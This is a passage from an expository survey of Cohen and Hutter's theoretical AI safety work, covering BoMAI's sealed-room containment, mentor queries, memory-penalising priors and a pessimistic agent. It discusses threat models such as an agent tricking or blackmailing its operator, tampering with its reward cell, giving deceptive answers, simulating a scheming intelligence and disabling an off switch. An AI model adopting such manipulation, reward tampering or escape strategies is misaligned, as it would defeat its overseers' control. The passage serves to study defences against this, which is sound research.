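The argument requires that no information leave the room during an episode, so Cohen and colleagues sketch a building to contain it. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and another concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams and cannot reach the computer. A pressure rise in either vacuum erases the computer's memory and sets off explosives that destroy the whole installation. Cohen and colleagues put the risk this poses to the operator well below a coal miner's. They even consider neutrinos, of which a human body stops about one every few years. The hardest problem is vibration through the solid support that holds up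 the glass box. They suggest noise cancellation followed by added random noise, but do not work out the engineering. They think a nation or a large company could afford the building.

### Planning, and asking a mentor

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its maximum a posteriori model $\hat\nu$, the world-model that is most probable given everything it has seen. It then either follows the plan with the highest expected reward for the episode under $\hat\nu$ or lets a human mentor choose every action in the episode. The mentor and the operator are different people.

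As with Mentee, the decision depends on the expected information gain, IG, from letting the mentor take over. The query probability for episode $i$ is

$$p_i=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designers choose. Suppose only two hypotheses remain, and they make opposite predictions about what will happen under the mentor. If BoMAI gives each a probability of one half, it expects to gain 1 bit, and with $\eta=1/2$ it defers with probability 0.5. If it is already 99% sure of one of them, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits, and the query probability falls to 0.04.

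### Performance with less and less help

The performance theorems, like Mentee's, assume that the true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ are realizable and that the prior has finite entropy. Finite entropy roughly means that identifying the true pair of hypotheses would take a finite number of bits on average.

The Limited Exploration theorem bounds the use of the mentor:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}.$$

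The proof is a matter of accounting.

1. BoMAI defers with probability $p_i$ and then expects to gain $\mathrm{IG}_i$, so it expects to gain at least $p_i\,\mathrm{IG}_i$ from the episode as a whole.
2. Since $p_i$ is at most $\eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i$, this gain is at least $p_i^2/\eta$.
3. The gains over all episodes cannot add up to more than the entropy of the prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, because BoMAI had only that much uncertainty to begin with.
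4. These are expectations under BoMAI's own beliefs. The true pair has weight $w(\pi^h)w(\mu)$ in those beliefs, so the real expectation can be larger by at most a factor of one over that weight.

With both prior weights at one in a thousand, an entropy of 20 bits and $\eta = 1$, the sum is at most 20 million. BoMAI could then have a query probability of 0.1 or more in up to 2 billion episodes on average, so the bound is of little practical help. The theorem also doesn't imply that the mentor can ever retire. For example, a query probability of $i^{-0.6}$ in episode $i$ satisfies it, but the mentor would handle about 630 of the first million episodes and infinitely many in all. Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of the agent could share one mentor, or that its owners could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied, giving up any guarantee of further improvement.

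The second main result is called Human-Level Intelligence. With probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same history, up to an error that goes to zero. The proof resembles Mentee's, but BoMAI plans with a single model, the maximum a posteriori model $\hat\nu$. The proof therefore also needs an earlier theorem of Hutter's, which shows that this model's predictions become accurate for the policy the agent follows. Under $\hat\nu$, BoMAI's plan is at least as good as the mentor's policy by construction. Since the predictions of $\hat\nu$ eventually become accurate for both, the plan is also at least as good in the true environment.

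The link between prediction error and asking for help is very weak, though. If the model is wrong by 0.1 about the probability of some possible episode, and the weight of the true pair never falls below $z$, the proof guarantees only about a $0.00013\,\eta z^3$ probability that BoMAI asks for help. For $z=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, that is one episode in 7.6 million. BoMAI cannot work out this threshold either, because that requires knowing which pair is true.

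"Human-level" means only that BoMAI does as well as this particular mentor. The paper says BoMAI should do vastly better because, unlike people, it would draw every available conclusion from its observations. The paper suggests that with enough data about cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor knew little about the subject. It labels this speculation.

### The memory cell

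The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from data. Cohen and colleagues found that accurate prediction does not guarantee that belief.

BoMAI's computer stores each reward in a memory cell. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in another, it is whatever number the cell ends up holding. As long as nobody has interfered with the cell, the two models make the same predictions about everything BoMAI has seen, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities. But under the second model, BoMAI has a reason to control the outside world, because it could get the maximum reward by tricking the operator into leaving the room and starting a process that later changes the cell.

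This is the gap in on-policy learning again, because the models' predictions differ only for plans that BoMAI has never carried out. Cohen and his coauthors had drawn a causal diagram of the room in which no path led from BoMAI's actions through the outside world to the current episode's rewards. They conclude that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee that an agent in the situation it depicts will behave well. Cohen later wrote that it had taken months to notice the second model.

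### A price on memory

Their solution is a prior that favours the first model. Each of BoMAI's world-models is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The machine reads BoMAI's actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards on a third. It does its working on two more tapes, one of unlimited length and one with only $\ell$ cells.

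While an episode is running, the machine must produce observations and rewards, and it can use only the short tape as working memory. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape but cannot produce output. A model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so each additional cell it uses on the short tape makes the model less probable.

A model in which the reward is the operator's entry can keep the outside world fixed during an episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited tape, so the short tape has to hold only the state of the room. A model in which the reward is the cell's later contents must still output the reward during the episode, so it has to compute in advance, on the short tape, what the operator will do outside and what will happen to the computer.

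Suppose this takes 20 extra cells and $\beta$ is 0.1. The second model then starts with $10^{20}$ times less weight than the first, if the two are otherwise equal. It can catch up only by predicting better. If it assigned the actual observations twice the probability that the first did in every episode, it would catch up after 67 episodes.

The penalty does not rule out the true environment. A room can be in only finitely many states, so a finite tape is enough to model it, and the unlimited tape can model everything that happens outside between episodes.

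### The Eventual Benignity theorem

The proof that BoMAI becomes harmless requires a definition of what it means for a black-box program to be about something in the world. A real-world feature is any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the real world. A world-model models a feature if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it produces have the same probabilities as the values of that feature. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in reality. A world-model is benign if it models some feature that, within an episode, does not depend on events outside the room caused by BoMAI's actions in that episode. The number the operator enters is such a feature, but the later contents of the memory cell are not.

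The theorem rests on the Space Requirements Assumption: any model that is accurate enough on the policy BoMAI follows, but is not benign, uses more memory during episodes than the true environment $\mu$ does. Given this assumption,

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\ P\big[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\big]=1.$$

The proof combines the assumption with two facts. With probability 1, $\hat\nu$ eventually becomes accurate. The probability that $\hat\nu$ eventually uses no more memory than $\mu$ can also be made as close to 1 as one likes by making $\beta$ small enough. Under the assumption, every accurate non-benign model uses more memory than $\mu$, so once $\hat\nu$ is accurate and uses no more memory than $\mu$, it must be benign.

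The claim about memory requires one more step, which combines all models larger than $\mu$ into a single rival. The probability that this rival's predictions beat the truth's by a factor of $c$ or more infinitely often is at most $1/c$. Therefore, if the truth starts with more than $c$ times the rival's weight, the rival leads infinitely often with probability at most $1/c$.

This condition is much more demanding than the example with 20 cells suggests, because the rival includes every larger model, however simple its program. Suppose a model's weight is its program's weight times the memory penalty, and the true program has a weight of one in a million. At $\beta=0.1$, the larger models together start with about 111,000 times the true model's weight, and the proof guarantees nothing. To bring the chance of failure down to one in a thousand, $\beta$ must be below about one in a billion.

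Such a severe penalty slows learning because it also applies to the model of the true environment. If that model needs 1,000 more cells than the smallest model, which is very few for a room with a person in it, its prior weight falls by a factor of $10^{9000}$. That weight is in the denominator of the bound on the use of the mentor, so a smaller weight makes the bound looser. Both guarantees still hold, but strengthening the safety guarantee makes the other less informative over any realistic length of time.

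### Does modelling more of the world take more memory?

The Space Requirements Assumption rests on the intuition that simulating a room and the world around it takes more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each of ten environments, they chose the agent with the narrowest network among the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables that describe the environment's state as a proxy for the size of the world.

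Tasks with more state variables generally used wider networks, but the pattern was loose. Balancing a pole on a cart, with 4 variables, used 24 units, and a two-legged walking task with 24 variables used 400. However, a pendulum task with 3 variables used only 8 units, while a car on a hill with 2 variables used 20. A harder version of the walking task had the same 24 variables but used 1,600 units.

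This is weak evidence because most of these networks choose actions rather than predict what the environment will do, and their designers had no reason to make them as narrow as possible. The paper presents it only as a sign that the assumption is testable. It also describes a better test, which nobody had yet run, of whether modelling an environment takes more memory than modelling part of it.

Even a clear result there would leave two doubts. First, the assumption compares non-benign models that are very nearly accurate with a true model that is perfectly accurate, so a non-benign model might save memory by approximating the room and use that memory to model the outside world. Cohen and colleagues require the accuracy to be "sufficiently" high, which makes this harder, but they do not prove that it rules it out. Second, in the journal version they also count models that correspond to nothing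 recognisable as non-benign, so the assumption has to exclude those too. Comparing a room with a larger world gives little reason to expect that such models need extra memory.

A related objection came up in 2019, before the paper was published. Cohen posted an early version on a forum as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* to get criticism before it entered the academic record, and paid $365 in prizes for eight comments. The prior then penalised computing time, not memory. One prize went to the observation that a model already has to simulate the operator's mind to predict what the operator will type, and might reuse that work to predict what the operator will do after leaving. Cohen replied that the assumption holds unless the extra simulation is perfectly useful, meaning that no faster calculation gives the same predictions. The reply also works for a prior that penalises memory, but it means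 the safety margin could be very thin.

### Safety only in the limit

The theorem doesn't limit what BoMAI does before its model becomes benign, or establish when that happens. The paper argues informally that BoMAI would be safe in the meantime. BoMAI would quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor could teach it this in the first episodes. It would take much longer to form detailed plans about the outside world, which it never sees directly. By the time it could be dangerous, it would already know that such plans earn no reward. The paper admits that this argument is "hand-waving", and adds that nobody had proved even eventual unambitiousness for any other generally intelligent algorithm.

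In the forum discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a guarantee that holds only in the limit proves too little. Whenever a bad model leads BoMAI to act differently than the intended model would, the two models predict different results, and the bad one loses probability when its prediction turns out to be wrong. That can happen only finitely often. A theorem about the distant future therefore needs no special mechanism to exclude bad models, because they will all have failed by then. But each of them may first have led BoMAI to attempt something dangerous.

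Cohen replied that the machinery served a different purpose, which was to make BoMAI safe without any dangerous trial and error by giving the bad models too little weight to be chosen. Christiano accepted the aim but thought that the theorem established less than intended, and that other bad models might cause trouble in the same way as the memory-based one. Christiano is right about the wording of the theorem, which covers only what happens eventually. The case for safety throughout rests on the construction and the informal argument.

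Christiano also found a flaw in the early prior. It penalized a program for running time but not for the time needed to write the program down, so a program could contain a table of precomputed answers for many episodes with almost no penalty. This comment won $90, and Cohen changed the prior.

The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai pointed out that the shortest program that predicts the operator well might be a simulation of some other intelligence. That intelligence would predict accurately until BoMAI relied on it, then change its predictions to make BoMAI serve the intelligence's own ends. Cohen argued that simulating a schemer that decides to predict must take longer than predicting directly. Dai answered that the direct predictor might be a far longer program. They did not settle the question, and the AAAI paper, which adds a penalty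 on memory, addresses it with an assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption.

### What the definitions take for granted

The definition of a benign model refers to the state of the real world, to causes and effects, and to a boundary between the room and everything else. Cohen and colleagues do not specify what the state of the world is. They say that a precise construction would be an enormous project, but that their argument only needs one to be possible. This is a fair defence of the proof, which uses the definition only through the Space Requirements Assumption. Without the construction, however, the assumption is harder to check, because testing whether a given program is benign would require it.

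The box raises a similar issue. The theorem assumes that no information leaves the box during an episode, but the design in the appendix only keeps the amount below a chosen number of bits. The design also assumes that information can travel only by vibration, moving matter, light or gravitational waves. The authors note that their result, like any in computer science, assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. That assumption is unusually important here because the agent's most worrying hypothesis concerns such tampering.

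No real machine could come close to running BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world under many hypotheses at once. The paper compares it to minimax, the idealised method of searching every line of play in a game. No computer can carry out that search for chess or Go, but minimax came before programs like AlphaZero.

### An operator who can be misled

BoMAI's reward is the operator's judgement, so a convincing answer gets as much reward as a correct one. The earlier theorem on corrupted rewards describes the same difficulty. An agent that sees only the ratings can never learn where they are wrong.

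Cohen and colleagues regard deception about the task as a nuisance that is not dangerous in itself and that people can correct by trial and error. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators return with a better understanding of the problem. They can ask for a new proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next, and they become harder to fool. Christiano was not convinced that this would keep pace with competitors whose AI systems were free to act in the world, because BoMAI would still be giving answers that look good to a person.

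Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who asks BoMAI whether a patient's symptoms call for emergency treatment. BoMAI would have an incentive to say no even if the true answer were yes, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end the rewards. Cohen conceded that BoMAI can do only tasks that the operator can reward without leaving.

Dai also raised a more direct safety concern, that BoMAI has an incentive to manipulate the operator, who eventually leaves the room. An operator who had picked up persuasive, harmful ideas might spread them, even though BoMAI had no interest in that result. Cohen answered that surprising catastrophic effects are unlikely unless something is optimising for them. Still, Cohen replaced "benign" in the paper's title with "unambitious", which was all the proof supported.

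The paper itself considers blackmail. BoMAI could threaten damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would be indifferent to whether the damage then happened. The paper's reply is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing, and that threatening a catastrophe is probably not BoMAI's most credible option. This reply works against an open threat because the operator knows about it, but it does not help in Dai's case, where the operator believes the advice is good and wants to act on it.

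### The journal version

The 2021 version appeared in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*. Its main technical addition is a complete prior. The AAAI paper had specified only the memory penalty and required the rest of the prior to have finite entropy. In the journal version, a machine with $S$ internal states and $\ell$ cells on its short tape has a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{S^2N_S}\;\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S},$$

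where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. A machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, so doubling the number of states costs as much as adding one cell. Cohen and colleagues prove that this prior has finite entropy, as the theorem on the mentor requires. They also adapt it into a general measure of how complex a string is when the programs that print it pay for memory.

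Two variants of BoMAI address the problem of answers that convince the operator without being correct. The first uses debate, an idea that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two agents in the room debate a yes-or-no question before the operator, and one is rewarded if the operator decides yes, the other if the operator decides no. The hope is that a false argument is harder to sustain against a capable opponent. In an ordinary debate, either agent could gain by seizing power and forcing the verdict, but in the room both agents lose if the door opens early.

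In the second variant, the operator gives no reward. Instead, the operator reads a description of an event at the end of the episode and enters the probability that it will happen. BoMAI's score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happens. When the operator enters 0.9, BoMAI scores −0.11 if the event occurs and −2.30 if it does not, so it does best by leaving the operator well informed. BoMAI predicts how events will turn out from a log of past results, using models in which its actions have no effect on the log, so it does not expect to be able to rig the outcome.

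This had been Cohen's original idea, but the 2019 forum post left it out for simplicity. Cohen noted in the discussion there that if the events are chosen at random, an agent asked how to cure cancer might ignore the question and teach the operator economics, because that would improve the operator's forecasts more. Choosing events related to the question might prevent this. The variant still needs the sealed room, because an agent free to act outside could raise its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

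## 2020: an agent that assumes the worst about new situations

BoMAI has no incentive to seek outside power only because it works in a sealed room. An agent that acts in the open needs some other protection. Designers can't program it to avoid every bad outcome, because nobody can list them all for a complex environment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, COLT 2020) instead describes an agent that is very unlikely to cause anything that has never happened before, including disasters nobody has thought of.

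Matthias Heger had already defined a reinforcement learner that maximises its worst-case return in 1994, and Chris Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that this much pessimism did more harm than good. Later researchers considered only the worst case within some margin of error around estimated probabilities. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods need roughly correct estimates for every state, so somebody must already have visited the failure states that the agent is supposed to avoid. Their own agent works in general environments. They adapted it from an optimistic agent by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, which plans for the best case because that encourages it to explore.

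### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts as an ordinary Bayesian learner, with a countable class of world-models that it reweights after every percept. The designers choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks its models by their current weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. This gives the top set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

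$$\pi_t^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta}V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

Cohen and Hutter call the minimum the pessimistic value of a policy. The pessimistic agent's $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the memory penalty of BoMAI's prior. The pessimistic agent becomes safer as its $\beta$ approaches 1, whereas BoMAI becomes safer as its $\beta$ approaches 0.

In the earlier example with two levers, the left lever is worth 0.90, and the right lever gives a reward of 1 forever under model B and none under model C. Suppose the agent has ruled out model A and gives B a weight of 0.95 and C a weight of 0.05. An agent that maximises expected reward pulls the right lever, because it is worth 0.95 on average. A pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.9$ also pulls it, since B alone makes up the top set. With $\beta=0.99$, the top set must include C, so the worst case for the right lever is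 0 and the agent stays on the left. A $\beta$ close to 0 leaves only the maximum a posteriori model in the set, and the agent plans with a single model, as BoMAI does.

### When the agent asks the mentor

If B is true, the agent with $\beta=0.99$ gets less reward than it could, and because it is pessimistic, it will never find this out on its own. It therefore has a mentor. The agent keeps a second set of hypotheses, the mentor-models, about what policy the mentor follows, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts.

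Mentee and BoMAI ask for help when they expect to learn a lot. The pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might earn more. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value $X_t$ of following that mentor-model in that world. It compares $X_t$ with $Y_t$, the pessimistic value of its own best policy, and defers if

$$X_t>Y_t+Z_t,$$

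where $Z_t$ is positive random noise, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent also defers whenever $Y_t=0$, that is, when every policy might lead to nothing. Cohen and Hutter call this the zero condition. The true rewards must always stay above some small positive number, so that the agent can eventually rule out a future without reward. The performance results depend on this requirement, but the safety result does not.

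In the lever example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to a mentor-model that pulls the right lever. It draws that model together with world B with probability 0.5 × 0.95. Then $X_t$ is 1, $Y_t$ is 0.9, and the noise is below the difference of 0.1 with probability 0.05. No other draw makes the agent ask, so the query probability is about 0.024, or once in 42 steps. If the mentor then pulls the right lever and the reward arrives, the agent rules out C and can pull the lever itself from then on. If the mentor pulls the left lever, the agent gives that mentor-model less weight and asks less often.

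### Catching up with the mentor

The performance results assume realizability for both sets of hypotheses. They depend on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call Merging of Top Opinions. It states that for any $\beta$ below 1, all the models in the top set converge to the truth with probability 1. The distance between two models is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event, however far in the future.

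Hutter had shown in 2009 that each model either converges to the truth or has its weight go to zero. That would be enough if the class were finite. In an infinite class, a new wrong model might enter the top set at every step and lose its weight only later. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of all the weights add up to 1, so none of the total weight is lost to an endless series of new models. After some time, the top set therefore contains only models from a fixed finite list, all of which converge. They thought someone must have already proved the result about limits, but could not find it in the literature.

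As before, convergence covers only the path the agent follows, so models B and C both count as having converged if the agent always pulls the left lever.

The main performance result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's, up to an error that goes to zero. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some world-model and mentor-model keep their weight forever and keep predicting a better result than the agent is getting, by some fixed margin. At those times the agent keeps deferring to the mentor with at least some fixed probability, so its top models become accurate about the mentor's next step. If the predicted gain came in that step, the agent could get it by copying the mentor once and then returning to its own policy. But its own policy already has the highest pessimistic value, so the gain must come later. The same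 reasoning applies to the next two steps, the next three, and so on, so the gain must lie ever further in the future, and discounting eventually makes it too small. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a supposed gain of 0.07, the contradiction appears once the argument reaches 349 steps ahead.

The query probability therefore goes to zero, because in the long run no hypothesis that keeps its weight predicts more reward than the agent already gets. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the paper in a comment under Cohen's forum post about it (2020), writing that the agent queries the mentor only finitely many times. Cohen and Hutter's result is weaker, because, as with BoMAI, the query probability can go to zero while the mentor still acts infinitely often.

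Neither result bounds how long any of this takes. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in general environments, apart from bounds on prediction error. In 2019 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had proved a regret bound for an agent with an expert mentor, but only for Markov decision processes and a finite list of models. Ebtekar and Cohen obtained a rate in the general setting in 2026, with a simpler agent. Like Mentee's theorem, the 2020 result compares agent and mentor on the same history, so it does not count what the agent has already lost in a trap, and safety needs a separate theorem.

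### Respecting precedent

An event $E$ is any set of histories that end with an action, and it happens when the agent's actual history, up to the action just taken, is in the set. For example, "the agent has just disabled its off switch" could be an event. Cohen and Hutter prove that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never make $E$ happen unless the mentor has already done so.

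For this, the class of world-models must contain every model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory, and checking whether $E$ has happened must fit within that limit at every step. If the class contains all models that run in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the history), then $E$ can be any event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. If the limit is of the order of $t^2$ for the first $t$ steps, each check may take time of the order of $t$.

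The proof has five steps.

1. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that copies the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pays a reward of 0 forever. A program can produce it by running $\mu$ and checking for $E$ at each step, so $\mu_E$ is in the class and has some prior weight. Call the ratio of the two prior weights $c_E=w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$.
2. As long as $E$ has not happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the weight of $\mu_E$ remains exactly $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$.
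3. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is more than $1-\beta$, the top set must contain it. All the other models together weigh less than $\beta$, and the set needs more than $\beta$.
4. With $\mu_E$ in the top set, any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action. In neither case does the agent cause $E$.
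5. The argument can therefore fail only if misleading data push the weight of $\mu$ down to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or lower.

The inverse of the true model's weight, $1/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$, gives a bound on the probability of that failure. Each new percept multiplies it by the mixture's probability for that percept divided by the true probability. Averaged over the percepts that $\mu$ produces, this factor is the sum of the mixture's probabilities for them, which is 1, or less if $\mu$ rules out percepts that the mixture allows. The inverse weight therefore does not rise on average, whatever policy the agent follows. A quantity that stays level on average, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, is called a martingale. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that is never negative reaches $c$ times its starting value with probability at most $1/c$. If the probability were higher, a gambler could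 make money on average in a fair game by stopping at that level. In the lever example with the original prior, where B has a weight of 1/4, the probability that this weight ever falls to 1/40 is at most 10% if B is true.

Setting $c$ so that the weight of $\mu$ just reaches the dangerous level gives the theorem:

$$P\big[\text{the agent is ever the first to cause } E\big]\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

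The model $\mu_E$ is much like the "hell" environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. That environment controls AIXI's behavior only because the prior gives it most of the weight. $\mu_E$ can control the pessimistic agent with only a tiny weight, because the agent takes a minimum over the models in its top set, and each model in that set counts fully regardless of its weight.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

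Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001 and describing the event takes 10 extra bits, so $c_E=2^{-10}$. Keeping the failure probability to 1% then requires $1-\beta$ to be at most 0.01 × 0.001 / 1,024, or about $10^{-8}$, so the top set has to cover 99.999999% of the agent's beliefs. Each further bit needed to describe the event halves the maximum for $1-\beta$.

| Extra bits to describe the event | Largest $1-\beta$ if $w(\mu)=0.001$ | Largest $1-\beta$ if $w(\mu)=0.5$ |
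|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁶ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

The 1% covers the agent's whole lifetime, not a single step. The same $\beta$ also covers every event with an equal or larger $c_E$, because the guarantee can fail for any of them only if the true model's weight falls to the same low level or below. Designers therefore need only an upper limit on the disaster's complexity, not a definition of it. Cohen's post gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

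Cohen and Hutter think the factor $w(\mu)$ is less of a problem than it seems. The mentor could choose all the actions for a long initial period, and the agent could then use its beliefs at the end of that period as its prior, which might give the true environment a large weight. This helps by a factor of 500 in the right-hand column of the table, but $c_E$ stays constant however much the agent learns. The complexity of the disaster is therefore the more serious problem, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to describe the death of everyone in terms of an agent's history.

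The theorem also covers only actions that bring about $E$ immediately. Cohen points out that taking an action that will probably lead to a catastrophe next year is also an event. But recognising that event may take much more computation than recognising the catastrophe, so it may be outside the class.

### An agent that always asks

A very high $\beta$ makes the agent cautious about everything, including the passage of time. Let $E$ be the arrival of step $t$. Any action at that step makes $E$ happen, so if $\mu_E$ is in the top set, every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent has to defer. Suppose that specifying $t$ takes $\log_2 t+2\log_2\log_2(t+1)$ bits, roughly what a standard code needs, and that the true environment has a weight of 0.001. With $1-\beta=10^{-8}$, the agent must then defer at each of about the first 1,000 steps for this reason alone. If the weight of the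 true environment has meanwhile risen to 0.5, the number of steps rises to about 166,000, because the weight of each copy rises with the weight of the original.

Cohen acknowledged in his post that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Shah made this the main criticism, writing that if $\beta$ is high enough to be confident of safety, the agent may always defer and so be useless. The theorem on queries rules out deferring forever, since the query probability goes to zero for any fixed $\beta$ below 1, but it gives no rate, so it only weakly answers the concern about waiting. Under a prior that favours short programs, a step number such as $10^{100}$ is also simple, so the agent could have reason to defer even that late. Ebtekar and Cohen credit the 2020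 paper with the observation that, under such a prior, confidence in a claim about all future rewards can grow more slowly than any computable function.

Shah liked the idea, though, and thought people underrated how much safety one could get just by keeping AI systems from doing drastic things in new situations. Shah compared it with an earlier method called inverse reward design. When a robot trained with that method first encounters lava, it concludes only that it doesn't know how good or bad lava is. If its guesses about lava's value average 0, it may still walk in unless it is also averse to risk. Shah doubted whether any rule that ignores what people value can exclude every catastrophe and still leave a useful agent.

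The theorem supports that doubt because it doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first catastrophe, so if it is equally simple to describe and no mentor can achieve it, the agent will probably never achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen say the same about their later agent and suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that they are safe.

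Nobody could run the agent except with very simple model classes. The paper includes an algorithm that approximates it by checking every possible history up to the point where later rewards no longer matter. With two actions, two observations, two rewards, a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the algorithm would have to check about $10^{414}$ histories for a single decision. Cohen imagined a practical version in which an adversary takes the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits all past observations but makes the plan look bad. This version might lose the safety guarantee, which Cohen listed among the reasons for "pessimism about pessimism." Researchers who train agents on fixed sets of recorded data have also adopted pessimism, in forms that run on real computers.

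### The agent does not become the mentor

A special case of the safety theorem covers actions to which the mentor gives probability zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes such an action before the mentor does, and the mentor never does, so the agent probably never takes one. Cohen and Hutter call this result "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It applies only if a program can work out, within the class's limits, which actions the mentor would never take. It also offers no protection against an action that the mentor takes with a probability of one in a billion.

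Even with $\beta$ very close to 1, the agent doesn't always simply behave like its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. They prove that for any $\beta$, the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half with probability 1.

The proof relies on the agent eventually having to do as well as the mentor from every point onwards, not just on average. The mentor's policy is always worth 3/4. Suppose the agent chooses tails and then strictly alternates between heads and tails. It would choose heads half the time, but because the lower reward comes first, its value with a discount factor of 0.9 would be only 0.737. To stay close to 0.75, it must follow each tails, within a limited number of steps, with a stretch containing more heads than tails. For this discount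 factor, the proof shows that the long-run share of heads is at least 51%.

An outside observer who suspects a small bias towards heads would therefore become 99% sure of it sooner or later, whereas the mentor's flips would probably never convince that observer. This is compatible with the safety theorem, even though "the observer becomes 99% sure" is an event that is easy to check, because with a high $\beta$ the flip that finally convinces the observer will almost certainly be one that the mentor made on the agent's behalf. The example shows that an agent that respects precedent can still take a long series of individually familiar actions that add up to something the mentor would hardly ever do. Cohen and Hutter view the example more favourably, since heads plainly brings more reward and the agent has learned this.

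A bias of one percentage point is far from superhuman performance, and the paper has no theorem that guarantees more. It argues only informally that the agent would have a real advantage over human mentors, and so over an agent that merely imitates them. According to Cohen and Hutter, a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that is 99% likely to be real, given what it has observed. They suggest, with some hesitation, that people overlook such patterns "very often". That is plausible for $\beta=0.99$, but the argument for safety relies on a much higher value. In the worked example, even an event of 10 bits required $\beta$ to be about 0.99999999, and people probably overlook far fewer patterns that an ideal reasoner could be that sure of.

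### Seizing the reward

Pessimism is also another answer to the problem that led to BoMAI's sealed room. If operators type in an agent's reward, two hypotheses might fit its data equally well: the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right, since it could change its strategy afterwards. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its top set would not try, because losing control of their computer would dissatisfy the operators, so the plan has a low value under the first hypothesis.

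BoMAI plans with a single model, so its designers had to make sure that the harmful model never ranked first. The pessimistic agent only needs to keep the harmless model in its top set. If that model has 10% of the agent's belief, any $\beta$ of 0.9 or more is enough. Cohen expected this kind of good behaviour at a much lower $\beta$ than the general theorem requires. The argument does not cover an agent that never considers the harmless model or gives it too little weight. Cohen and Hutter describe their case for the danger as a worrying informal argument and their case for the solution as a reassuring one, and recommend, "in the spirit of pessimism", taking the worrying one more seriously.

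"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" also proves a related result about incentives. With the same probability as in the safety theorem, no event that is covered by the theorem and has not yet happened is useful to the agent. Any plan that includes causing the event has a pessimistic value of 0 from the moment the event happens. If "the agent controls its own reward" is such an event, the agent gains nothing by causing it. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that agents benefit from seeking power, at least for forms of power that are simple enough to describe and that the mentor has never taken.

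### Infra-Bayesianism, and worlds outside the class

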